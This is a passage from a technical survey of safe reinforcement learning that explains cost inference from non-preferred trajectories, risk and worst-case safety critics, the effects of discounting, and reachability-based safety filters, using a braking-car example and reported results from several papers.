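| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

Across the four tasks, SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 93% lower than SAC's. But it never came close to the zero cost of the people it learned from, and it earned less reward than they did in three tasks. In the circling task, VICRL had a much lower cost than SafeQIL for nearly the same reward. The limit on Q-values may also help less than intended. Removing it in the goal task lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, though the results then varied much more between the three training runs.

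### Finding the risky steps in a bad trajectory

Accident reports and user complaints often identify a bad trajectory but not the step that made it bad. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from 50 trajectories marked as non-preferred and 200 unlabelled ones, some of which are also unsafe. All of them earn high rewards. The data contain no reward or cost for individual steps, and the agent can't try actions itself.

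SafeMIL uses *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of examples, called bags. Each bag contains K whole trajectories or short segments of them. SafeMIL draws one bag from the non-preferred trajectories and one from the unlabelled ones. If a fraction α of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, the second bag contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. For α = 10%, that is 57% with 8 trajectories and almost 100% with 128, the number used in the main experiments.

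A neural network gives every state-action pair a cost ĉ between 0 and 1. The score of a bag is the average discounted cost of its trajectories, and training makes the non-preferred bag score higher than the unlabelled one by minimising

loss = −log[ exp(S_bad) / (exp(S_bad) + exp(S_unlabelled)) ]

Suppose every non-preferred driver holds the speed in (4,6), but only half of the unlabelled drivers do. If all costs are 0, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Giving this action a cost of 1 raises the scores to 1 and 0.5, ignoring discounting, and lowers the loss to 0.47. All the drivers hold the speed in (4,10), so giving that action a cost raises both scores equally and doesn't change the loss. Training therefore assigns costs to steps that are more common in the non-preferred trajectories.

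Like the classifier that Chirra and colleagues trained on whole stretches, the cost model can therefore rate harmless steps as dangerous when they often accompany dangerous ones. For example, braking in (4,2) gets a high cost because drivers do it only after holding the speed in (4,6).

SafeMIL then trains a policy to imitate the unlabelled trajectories, weighting each by exp(−C/β), where C is the trajectory's estimated cost and β is set to 0.5. A trajectory with a cost of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.82, and one with a cost of 2 gets 0.02.

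The appendix to *SafeMIL* (2025) reports results for six simulated tasks. In the table, 0 is the cost of a constrained algorithm given the true rewards and costs, and lower is better.

| Task | Imitating all unlabelled data | Best other method | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
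| Circle within boundaries | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Reach goals | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Press buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was much safer than the alternatives in the speed-limit tasks and kept most of the reward. It did far worse than a simpler ranking method in the circling task and no better than plain imitation in the button task. The headline result, a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best other method, is hard to interpret because it is based on ratios of costs measured from a reference point. These ratios become very large when SafeMIL's cost is close to that point and have no clear meaning when the costs are negative.

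The data also made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because the unlabelled trajectories came only from the safest and least safe quarters of the original collection, which excluded moderately risky ones. The proof that non-preferred bags score higher likewise assumes that all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs.

### From inferred costs to a critic

The same researchers removed this restriction in *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, AAMAS 2026). They again use 50 non-preferred trajectories, but the unlabelled data now include every level of cost. The method compares individual pairs of five-step segments and trains a cost model to give the non-preferred segment a higher total cost. It also trains the model to represent steps from the same segment similarly, which lowered the final policy's cost in five of the six tasks.

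OSIL then trains a safety critic on the inferred costs, using the Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards. The policy learns to imitate the data while keeping the critic's estimate low. OSIL gives the critic more weight when the policy's actions have higher estimated costs than those in the data. Averaged over the same six tasks, OSIL's safety results were nearly 2.8 times better than those of the best alternative, and its costs were close to those of a constrained algorithm with full information.

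*OSIL* (2026) checks whether its cost model learned the right constraint by comparing the estimated and true total costs of the unlabelled trajectories. They matched well in three tasks and only partly in the other three. Even a good match doesn't show that the model assigns cost to the right steps, because the same total can be distributed across a trajectory in many ways. A more direct test replaced the inferred costs with the true ones, which made almost no difference in the speed-limit tasks and improved the results in the circling task. In the goal and button tasks, the policy trained on inferred costs was safe but earned less reward, which suggests that the model also assigned costs to harmless behaviour.

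The results also depend on which trajectories people mark. In the circling task, safety declined gradually as the number of non-preferred trajectories fell from 50 to 5, or as the share of wrongly marked ones rose. OSIL still did better than the alternatives with 20% marked wrongly. Including trajectories that were bad only because they earned little reward did much more harm, and neither OSIL nor any of the other methods then learned a safer policy in the two tasks tested. An agent can earn little by standing still, circling or going the wrong way, and 50 examples are too few to cover all of these as well as the dangerous behaviour.

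## Training a critic to estimate the probability of future failure

A safety critic can learn from inferred costs, as in OSIL, or from a yes-or-no failure label. A critic trained on the label is a risk critic, and its score is roughly the probability that an action ends in failure. The label only has to mark the failure set, because training passes each failure back along the path that led to it, so designers don't have to choose a fear radius. SQRL (Srinivasan et al., 2020) and Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) both train a risk critic with the same equation.

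### The risk equation

Let c be the failure label of state s: 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates the expected discounted sum of these labels from s onwards, and the episode ends at the first failure. If s is a failure, the sum is 1 and nothing follows. If s is not a failure, the sum so far is 0, and the rest is the same sum started one step later and multiplied by γ. A factor of (1 − c) joins the two cases:

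Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

As in the Bellman equation for rewards, a′ is the action that some chosen policy takes in the next state s′, but γ is now the discount factor for costs. Because at most one label in an episode equals 1, the sum reduces to

Q(s,a) = E[γ^τ]

where τ is the number of steps until the failure, and γ^τ counts as 0 if the agent never fails.

The driver who holds a speed of 4 passes through (4,10), (4,6) and (4,2) before crashing at (4,−2). With γ = 0.9, the crash scores 1 and each earlier state scores 0.9 times the score of the next, so (4,2) scores 0.9, (4,6) scores 0.81 and (4,10) scores 0.729. A driver who brakes from (4,10) stops with four cells to spare, so (4,10) scores 0 for that driver.

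An agent that doesn't know the probabilities of the next states can learn from recorded steps instead. For each step, training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation:

loss = ( Q(s,a) − [c + (1 − c) · γ · Q_target(s′,a′)] )²

Suppose the network's score for holding in (4,6) is 0.2, and Q_target's score for holding in (4,2) is 0.5. The bracket is then 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, so the update raises the 0.2 towards 0.45. Once the score for (4,2) has risen to its correct value of 0.9, the bracket becomes 0.81. The effect of the crash therefore spreads to the scores of earlier states one step at a time.

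Q_target is the *target network*, a delayed copy of the critic. Without the copy, every update to the critic would also move its own target, which can make training unstable. In most of the Recovery RL tasks, the copy moved 0.5% of the way towards the current network after each update. Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained two critics and used the higher estimate, so that errors would tend to overestimate the probability of failure. A final layer kept every output between 0 and 1.

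### When the score is a probability

With γ = 1, Q is the probability of ever failing, but only because the episode ends at the first failure. If the episode continued, an agent that crashed into a wall and stayed there for three steps would add 3 to the sum instead of 1, and Q would be the expected number of steps spent in failure.

Setting γ = 1 makes the equation hard to learn from. A car parked at (0,4) stays where it is, so its equation is Q = Q, which any number satisfies. If the untrained network's estimate starts at 0.5, no update will correct it. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes Q = 0.9 · Q, which only 0 satisfies. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) states more generally that the undiscounted equation is usually not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not bring different starting estimates together. With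 the discounted equation, each update shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size.

Li and colleagues imagine that the episode stops at random after each step with probability 1 − γ. The discounted score is then exactly the probability that the agent fails before the episode stops. For the driver who holds the speed, with γ = 0.9, this is the probability that the episode lasts the three steps to the crash, 0.9³ = 0.729. Such an episode lasts nine steps on average, so failures in the distant future add little to the score. As γ approaches 1, the score approaches the probability of ever failing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves this limit for the probability of reaching any given state.

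The random stopping time also makes it possible to train the critic without a target network. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) draws a random number of steps for each recorded state and action, with short horizons more likely than long ones, and trains a yes-or-no classifier to predict whether the recorded run failed within that time. The classifier's estimated chance of failure is the discounted risk, apart from a shift of one step in the counting. But the labels come from the recorded runs, so they describe the mixture of policies that produced the data, whereas the risk equation lets the designer take a′ from another policy. Runs that reached the time limit also count as survivals, even if the agent was about to fall.

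### Whose future behaviour the critic evaluates

The scores depend heavily on the choice of a′. The table gives the scores of the three actions in (4,10), with γ = 0.9, for two drivers who take over after that action.

| Action in (4,10) | Driver then holds the speed | Driver then brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.656 | 0 |
| Hold | 0.729 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 0.729 | 0.729 |

If a′ comes from a task policy that keeps the speed constant, every action scores above 0.65. Any risk threshold below that rules out all three actions, although two are harmless. The scores are correct for the task policy acting alone, but not when a safety filter intervenes. Old data can also make the critic overestimate risk. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the data include runs from a reckless early policy, a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless ones followed it.

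SQRL's critic estimates the probability of future failure under the task policy after removing every action that the critic scores above the risk threshold ε. Each estimate therefore depends on later actions being filtered in the same way. This definition is circular, because the scores determine which actions the agent may take later, and those actions determine what the scores should be.

Sometimes no set of scores is consistent with the decisions the filter makes from them. Suppose that driving fast on an icy road carries a 1% chance of a crash at every step and crawling carries none. With γ = 0.9, driving fast all the time scores 0.083, and driving fast for one step and then crawling scores 0.009. Suppose also that the filter refuses any action that scores above 0.05. If the filter will refuse fast driving later, fast driving now scores 0.009, so the filter should allow it. If the filter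 will allow fast driving later, fast driving now scores 0.083, so the filter should refuse it. The scores of a critic trained on this definition may therefore keep crossing the threshold.

In practice, SQRL departs from its own definition. Srinivasan and colleagues collect the critic's data with the filtered policy but draw a′ from the unfiltered one. Early in training, the critic rated most actions as likely to fail, and drawing a′ from the filtered policy would have led it to reject safe actions that earn reward. Since a′ determines which policy's future the equation describes, the trained critic is closer to one for the unfiltered policy. The difference between the two policies should shrink later, because SQRL also trains the task policy to prefer actions that the filter allows.

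Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policy keeps its discounted failure probability below ε if the critic is exact and its training data cover everything the agent will meet. They also assume that every state outside the failure set has an action that can lead to another state outside it. In a deterministic environment, this assumption rules out dead ends, where failure is not yet present but unavoidable. The braking car violates it in (2,0), where all three actions hit the wall.

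Recovery RL evaluates the *composite policy*, which follows the task policy until its action scores above ε and then switches to a recovery policy. Suppose the task policy always holds the speed and the recovery policy brakes. Holding in (4,10) leads to (4,6), where holding again would score 0.81, so the recovery policy brakes there and at each later step. The car stops, so holding in (4,10) correctly scores 0. This result depends on the recovery policy already working. The definition is also circular in the same way as SQRL's.

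In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed evaluating the safest available policy instead, arguing that Recovery RL's critic reflects the task policy's poor skills. They compare this to a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times, decides that narrow roads are dangerous and stops practising on them. The beginner could continue if an expert were able to take over in time. Thananjeyan and colleagues define Recovery RL's critic for the composite policy, so the objection applies mainly to pre-training, when the task policy can't yet avoid unsafe states.

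### Separating dead ends from recoverable states

To evaluate the safest policy, one replaces the policy's action a′ with the action that has the lowest risk:

Q*(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[min Q*(s′,a′)]

where the minimum is over a′. No other policy can have a lower score, so every action that passes under the task policy's critic also passes under this one at the same threshold. The agent can therefore explore at least as much.

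Zhang and colleagues show that this critic can also find the exact boundary of the dead ends. They assume that the environment has no randomness and that a failure follows soon once it has become unavoidable. Let H be the largest possible number of steps from the action that makes a failure unavoidable to the failure itself. (Zhang and colleagues start counting at the dead end and charge the failure one step earlier, which leads to the same formula.)

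- If an action leads to a recoverable state, the safest policy avoids failure from there for good, so the action scores 0.
- If an action leads to a dead end, even the safest policy fails within H steps, so the action scores at least γ^H.

In a recoverable state, every action scores either 0 or at least γ^H. A filter that rejects actions scoring γ^H or more therefore keeps the agent out of every dead end without rejecting any safe action. For a car with a top speed of 5, the longest delay occurs when the driver accelerates from (4,14) to (5,9), which leaves the car one cell short of the 10 it needs to stop. Even with constant braking, it hits the wall five steps after that action. The threshold γ^H is then 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and any lower positive threshold also works if the critic is exact. The gap between 0 and 0.59 leaves room for estimation errors, but a lower discount factor narrows it. With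 γ = 0.5, the gap is only 0.03.

A critic for any other policy would also keep the agent out of dead ends at the same threshold, because a dead end's score is at least as high under every other policy. But it would also rule out some safe actions, as the hold-speed column in the table shows.

When outcomes are random, the clear gap disappears. On the icy road, the safest policy is to crawl, so a critic for that policy scores driving fast as if the car will crawl from the next step on. The score is always 0.009, which passes a threshold of 0.05. But the task policy can choose to drive fast again at every step, and the score doesn't include these repeated risks. After 100 such steps, the probability of a crash is 63%. A critic for the unfiltered policy gives driving fast a score of 0.083, so the threshold rules it out from the start. Zhang and colleagues choose a small threshold to deal with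 uncertainty, which lowers the risk accepted at each step but doesn't limit the total.

The equation still holds in a random environment. Li and colleagues prove a version of it for the highest achievable probability of staying safe, and extend it to agents that don't know which environment they are in. Their critic takes as input both the physical state and the agent's belief about the environment. Suppose the agent in (4,4) thinks the car is equally likely to have the strong or the weak brakes described earlier. Only the strong brakes would stop the car, so the chance of a crash is 50% even under the best policy. For an agent that has already tested the brakes, the chance in the same physical state is either 0% or 100%.

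### What discounting hides

If failure is certain to happen in n steps, the critic gives it a score of γ^n. With γ = 0.9, the score is 0.109 at 21 steps and 0.098 at 22, so an agent with a threshold of 0.1 can detect an inevitable crash at most 21 steps ahead.

A threshold of 0.1 is low enough for a car with a top speed of 5 but not for a much faster one. At a speed of 30, an action that leaves the car one cell short of its stopping distance leads to a crash 30 steps later. The action scores only 0.042, so the filter allows it. By the time the score exceeds 0.1, the car can no longer stop in time. By the dead-end argument, the threshold must be no higher than γ^H.

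The published settings for SQRL and Recovery RL give a much shorter lookahead. The last column below is calculated from their values of γ and ε.

| Setting | γ | ε | Certain failure noticed at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps ahead |
| Recovery RL, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps ahead |
| Recovery RL, lifting a block near a moving arm* | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps ahead |
| Recovery RL, physical surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps ahead |

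*With the recovery policy that plans using a learned model of the environment.

These horizons are less of a concern because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose γ and ε for the best ratio of successes to violations on each task. In their two simplest navigation tasks, the control input sets the velocity directly, so the agent has little momentum and can turn away from an obstacle at the last moment. The same settings would be a poor guide for a heavy vehicle.

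Raising γ can also make safe and unsafe states difficult to tell apart. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' plots of the critic, high scores spread out from the obstacles as γ increased. This would be expected if the evaluated policy usually crashes eventually. A driver who holds a speed of 4 from (4,40) hits the wall after 11 steps, so the state scores 0.31 with γ = 0.9 and 0.90 with γ = 0.99. Under the safest policy, it scores 0 with either value. The choice of policy is therefore part of the reason for using a low discount factor.

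Discounting also means that a threshold of 0.1 does not limit the probability of failure to 10%. With γ = 0.9, it permits an 11% chance of crashing at the next step, or a 29% chance of crashing at the tenth step. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a lower bound on the expected time to failure from a discounted safety value. Rewritten in terms of a risk score Q, the bound is log Q / log γ, or about 22 steps for a score of 0.1. However, a long expected time to failure does not rule out immediate danger. A car with an 11% chance of crashing at the next step and no risk afterwards also scores 0.1, and its expected time to failure is infinite.

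Discounting never reduces the value of a possible failure to 0, because it multiplies each failure by a positive number. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that the discounted probability of safely reaching a target region is above 0 in exactly the states where the undiscounted probability is. With exact values, a threshold of 0 would therefore catch every possible failure. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly 0, even for safe actions, so a real filter needs a positive threshold.

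### Avoiding or correcting the discount

The discount is unnecessary if the critic only looks ahead for a limited time. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a critic for *options*, fixed sub-routines such as "drive to the next junction on the left". The critic estimates the probability that the whole option o runs safely:

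P(s,o) = E[ p(s,a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(s′,o) ) ]

Here p(s,a) is the probability that the next action is safe, given by a set of logical rules, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends in s′. If every option ends within N steps, the equation has a single solution, and applying it N times reaches that solution from any starting estimate. The solution doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options, because each option's behaviour is fixed. The critic can therefore be trained on data from any policy for choosing between them.

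Ascari and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On the larger of two maps, an agent with a pre-trained critic committed almost no violations. A critic trained alongside the task policy reduced violations by 87% compared with the same options without a safety mechanism, and by 83% compared with a constrained algorithm. The task was made easier by correct rules and noise-free sensors. The critic doesn't account for anything that happens after an option ends, so an option would count as safe even if the car reached the junction safely but too fast to stop for the wall behind it.

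When the agent has to look further ahead, it can keep the discount and correct the result. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. Their value, like a risk score, combines a probability with a delay:

discounted value ≈ φ · P(success), where φ = E[γ^T | success]

Here T is the time of arrival, and φ is the average discount over successful runs. With γ = 0.999, the value used in the experiments, a success that is certain but 1,000 steps away has a value of only 0.37. If an agent is required to succeed with a probability of 50%, this value would wrongly indicate that it can't.

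Pan and colleagues train a second network to estimate φ. After each successful run, they label every state on the path with γ^(number of steps left). They ignore unsuccessful runs. Dividing the discounted value by φ gives an estimate of the success probability. On FrozenLake, a small grid world with holes in the ice, the corrected estimates were considerably closer to the true probabilities. In the control tasks, the correction lowered the agent's costs, and the agent still reached the target often enough. However, the corrected value can exceed the true success probability, which the uncorrected value is guaranteed not to do.

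Discounting bias is more serious in a risk critic than in a critic that predicts success, because underestimating the probability of failure leads to crashes rather than excess caution. Dividing by φ still corrects the bias in principle. If one driver in four crashes three steps after (4,10) and the others stop, the discounted risk is 0.25 · 0.729 = 0.18, and dividing by φ = 0.729 recovers the true 25%. However, φ must now be estimated from failed runs, which a cautious agent seldom produces. The division also magnifies errors. For a crash 30 steps away with γ = 0.9, φ is 0.042, so an error of 0.01 in the risk score becomes an error of 0.24 in the probability.

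The correction also doesn't give the critic more to learn from, because a yes-or-no label provides no information until the run succeeds or fails. Pan and colleagues compared their plain equation with a version that also uses graded values for the states along the way, applying the correction to both. After equal training, agents using the plain equation reached the target in 32% to 47% of runs across four tasks, while agents using graded values reached it in 78% to 94%.

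## Training a critic to estimate the worst violation ahead

If a car stops one cell short of the wall, a risk critic trained on a yes-or-no label learns nothing about how close the car came, because the label is 0 throughout the run. A worst-case critic can learn from such a near miss. It needs a *margin* h(s), a number that is positive if the state violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, h can be minus the number of free cells before the wall, which gives −6 in state (4,6), and +1 when the car is one cell into the wall.

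The critic estimates the smallest achievable maximum of h along the path ahead:

V(s) = min over policies of [ max over time of h ]

From (4,10), a driver who brakes immediately stops with 4 free cells, and no driver can stay farther from the wall, so V = −4. In general, V is the number of cells the car needs to stop minus the number it has. V is 0 at (4,6), +1 at (4,5) and −54 at (4,60). A state is recoverable exactly when V ≤ 0, and |V| is then the number of spare cells.

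This value comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can reach a given set or be forced into it. The traditional method solves for V on a grid of states. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have applied it only to systems with at most six state variables, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) showed how an agent can learn an approximation of V instead, and tested this on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

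### Why the update needs a discount

The worst violation ahead is either the current margin or the worst violation from the next state onwards, whichever is larger:

V(s) = max( h(s), min V(s′) )

where the minimum is over the actions. This equation has the same weakness as the risk equation with γ = 1. For the car parked at (0,4), it becomes V = max(−4, V), which any number from −4 upwards satisfies.

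*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true value is the smallest solution of the undiscounted equation, so the other solutions are too cautious but not dangerous. The paper adds a term to the training loss that pushes all scores down towards the smallest solution, but training on the undiscounted equation is still not guaranteed to converge in general.

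Fisac and colleagues' update mixes in the current margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max( h(s), min V(s′) )

The equation now has only one solution for the parked car, −4. Taking a maximum or a minimum never increases the largest difference between two sets of estimates, so repeated updates converge as they do for the discounted risk equation.

### Dead ends that pass as recoverable

The discount also changes the answer. Suppose the margin is only a label, with h = +1 for a crash and −1 otherwise, and γ = 0.9. For a driver who brakes at every step from (4,5), working backwards from the crash gives:

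- (1,−1) scores 1
- (2,0) scores −0.1 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.8
- (3,2) scores −0.1 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.62
- (4,5) scores −0.1 + 0.9 · 0.62 = 0.458

A dead end n steps before the crash scores 2γ^n − 1, which is 0.06 for six steps and −0.04 for seven. A car at speed 8 with 27 free cells ahead needs 28 to stop, so it will hit the wall in seven steps. Its score is negative, so it is wrongly classified as recoverable.

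With this label, the worst-case critic is a risk critic on a different scale. If Q is the discounted risk, then V = 2Q − 1, so a limit of 0 on V is the same as a risk threshold of 0.5. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the lookahead from 6 steps to 68, and raising it to 0.999 extends the lookahead to 692. But errors then shrink by as little as 0.1% per update, so learning becomes slower and less stable.

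A graded margin can also help. The label assigns −1 to every state before the crash, as if each were fully safe, and this pulls the score down. Suppose h is instead −1 at 40 free cells, rises evenly to 0 at the wall and is +1 for a crash. The car at speed 8 then scores 0.31, and the critic correctly classifies its state as a dead end. The margin's scale matters, though. With h equal to minus the number of free cells and γ = 0.9, the dead end (5,9) scores −0.86, although its crash is only four steps away, because the large negative margins before the crash outweigh a violation of just one cell.

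In a deterministic system, this discount never raises a score, so its errors can only make a state look safer than it is. Under the random-stopping interpretation of γ, the agent counts as having survived if the episode stops early. When the agent must also reach a target, stopping early counts as not having arrived, so the errors are in the cautious direction. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, for any γ, its discounted update never classifies the task as possible from a state where it is impossible.

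El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the problem by multiplying a margin t steps ahead by γ^t, which cannot change its sign. They prove that this update also converges to a single solution. With the crash label and unlimited lookahead, a dead end scores γ^n and a recoverable state scores 0, as in a risk critic for the safest policy. If the scores are exact, no dead end passes as safe, but one whose crash is far off scores so close to 0 that a small network error can hide it.

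Even with a suitable discount, information about a crash spreads back only one step per update. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the largest margin over a random number of recorded steps, sometimes including the critic's own estimate at the end. The number of steps averages 100 before it is cut to fit the recording. The method was tested on a humanoid robot that had to keep its balance or avoid thrown balls. The table shows how often the critic rated a state as safe when that state led to a violation.

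| Task | One-step discounted update | Multi-step update |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49% | 0.2% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 60% | 6.5% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 60% | 6.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 45% | 20% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72% | 31% |

A one-step version without the γ discount did about as badly in simulation as the discounted one, so the slow spread of information was probably the main problem. All the critics trained for only 2,000 steps, which favours the faster method. They also evaluated a fixed policy, so a state counted as unsafe if that policy failed from it, even if another policy could have recovered.

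### Earning reward or limiting the damage

A policy can satisfy a constraint of V ≤ 0 only from recoverable states. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (RCRL), a 2022 method that Ganai and colleagues describe, therefore gives the agent two objectives:

- in a recoverable state, maximise the reward while keeping the worst violation ahead at or below 0
- in an unrecoverable state, ignore the reward and minimise the worst violation ahead

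In (4,10), the car may hold its speed to cover more cells. In (4,5), it should brake so that it hits the wall at speed 1 instead of 4. This works as intended only if the margin measures the damage. If every crash scores +1, the discounted critic still gives braking a better value, but only because braking delays the crash.

An expected-cost constraint with a budget of 0 would also forbid every violation, but costs are never negative, so the network's estimate would have to be exactly 0 to satisfy it. The worst-case value can be clearly negative in safe states, which leaves room for errors. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which applies the split to recorded data, makes this argument for the worst-case value.

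### Safe Score Matching

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) presents a method, SSM, that applies the split while the agent learns. SSM is designed for situations with more than one safe option. For example, a drone in front of an obstacle can pass on the left or the right, but a policy that outputs one average action with some noise may steer between the two, toward the obstacle. SSM can learn both routes because it uses a *diffusion policy*, which starts from a random action and refines it in five steps.

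SSM takes one action from the policy and seven random variations of it, and scores all eight with the safety critic to decide which objective applies. If the lowest score is at or below 0, the state counts as recoverable, and training moves the policy's actions towards higher reward where the critic rates them as safe. Otherwise, training moves the policy's actions towards a lower worst violation. The critic uses Fisac and colleagues' update, with γ = 0.999 on the flight tasks.

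On three simulated flight tasks, SSM had the lowest tracking error for a drone moving in two dimensions, the lowest final error for one moving in three, and the highest success rate at stabilising an F-16. On the last two tasks, its predictions that a starting state was safe were correct more often than those of any other method. On the first, where the reference path repeatedly approached the limit, SSM classified the fewest states as safe, and another method was more accurate.

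Li and colleagues also tested two running and swimming tasks with a speed limit. The table lists violations as the average number of steps above the limit per 1,000-step episode. CAL and ALGD constrain the expected cost to 25 such steps. RAC implements RCRL, and RESPO uses the same split but with a probability of violation instead of the worst violation.

| Method | Running: reward | Running: violations | Swimming: reward | Swimming: violations |
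|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| SSM | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |

SSM had by far the fewest violations and kept a competitive reward. RAC's result shows that a worst-case objective is not enough to prevent violations. In two of its five running experiments, the learned weight on the constraint fell to about zero, and the agent then broke the limit at almost every step.

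The diffusion policy may account for much of SSM's advantage. In a navigation task, Li and colleagues gave a diffusion policy an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a budget of 0. This policy earned a reward of 36.3 at a cost of 1.3, compared with 36.1 and 1.0 for SSM. A conventional policy with the same constraint earned 29.0 at a cost of 5.7.

SSM's safety also depends on the accuracy of its critic. If the critic is never wrong by more than some amount, lowering the limit from 0 by that amount ensures that SSM never treats an unsafe action as safe. Li and colleagues prove this but left the limit at 0, and they note that a bound on the critic's error is hard to establish. Of 500 test flights of the three-dimensional drone, 2.2% violated the constraint. With 32 candidate actions instead of 8, none did, but the final error rose from 0.32 to 0.45. Li and colleagues have not tested SSM on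 a real robot.

### Control barrier functions

A simple safety filter lets the task policy act until the critic predicts that the next action would lead to an unrecoverable state, then switches to the safest action. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that this switching makes behaviour jerky when the task policy keeps steering towards such states.

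A *control barrier function* makes the filter act earlier and more gently. It measures how safe a state is, and the filter limits how fast that safety may fall. With −V as the measure, the condition for a recoverable state is

V(s′) ≤ α · V(s), with α between 0 and 1

For the car with h equal to minus the number of free cells, −V is the number of spare cells beyond the stopping distance. With α = 0.5, the car may use up at most half of its spare cells in one step. In (4,14) it has 8. Accelerating would leave it one cell short, holding its speed would leave 4, and braking would leave all 8, so it may hold or brake. In (4,10), holding again would use up all 4 spare cells, so the car has to brake. With α = 0, it could hold its speed until (4,6), the last state from which it can stop.

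The filter executes the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposed:

minimise the distance between a and a_task, subject to Q(s,a) ≤ α · V(s)

Q(s,a) is the worst violation ahead after taking action a in state s. If the task policy selects acceleration in state (4,14), this filter holds the speed, whereas a switching filter would brake. The exact undiscounted value permits at least one action in every recoverable state, but a learned approximation may permit none.

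A yes-or-no margin removes most of the benefit because, without discounting, every recoverable state scores −1 and every unrecoverable state +1. The filter then permits every action until the last moment, whatever the value of α. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found nearly the same problem in critics trained on labelled camera images (*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, 2025). They trained the margin to change gradually between safe and failed states, without collecting more labels. They also trained the critic on the task policy's actions, because a critic trained only on safe behaviour is inaccurate for other actions. On a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents, the rate of safe success rose from 38% with a switching filter to 80% with their method.

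Rao and colleagues combine reward and safety in one value, which removes the need for a separate filter. The safety value caps the expected reward the agent gets credit for. Their agents had almost no violations at test time in simulation. However, the method compares reward with a physical margin, so the designer has to put the two on a common scale.

### Choosing between a worst-case critic and a risk critic

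In a random environment, the worst violation ahead varies by outcome, and averaging over outcomes can let a large safety margin in one hide a crash in another. Suppose an action leads to a crash (V = 1) in 10% of cases and otherwise leaves 10 spare cells (V = −10). The average is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−10) = −8.9, which looks very safe. A risk critic would estimate the crash probability, which is 10% before discounting.

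The critic can also assume the worst possible outcome at each step, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) does for disturbances to a car. This works if the disturbances have a realistic limit, but brake failures that can happen at any step on ice have no such limit. For random environments, Ganai and colleagues recommend replacing the margin with a 0-or-1 label, which turns the worst-case critic into a risk critic for the safest policy.

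The choice between a risk critic and a worst-case critic often depends on the available labels. A risk critic needs only yes-or-no labels, which people can easily supply, and a worst-case critic trained on the same labels has no more information. If a sensor measures distance, height or speed, the worst-case critic can use a graded margin to learn from runs without failures and to distinguish a light impact from a severe one.

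The two critics also let a designer specify different kinds of tolerance. A designer who accepts a small chance of dropping a cheap object can set a risk threshold, although discounting makes its meaning approximate. A limit on the worst violation cannot specify a probability such as 1%, but it can require the car to keep two spare cells. That rule is more useful when the car's movements are predictable and the main uncertainty is a small error in the measured distance.

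## Collecting demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, and what to do without them

If a risk critic trains only on safe runs, every step is labelled 0, so it can fit the data perfectly by scoring every action 0. A worst-case critic with a graded margin learns more from such runs, but it still has to extrapolate to states and actions they don't cover. Both work better with unsafe demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories that violate the constraint or show risky behaviour. The designer has to obtain these without wrecking the machine.

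### Ways to fail cheaply

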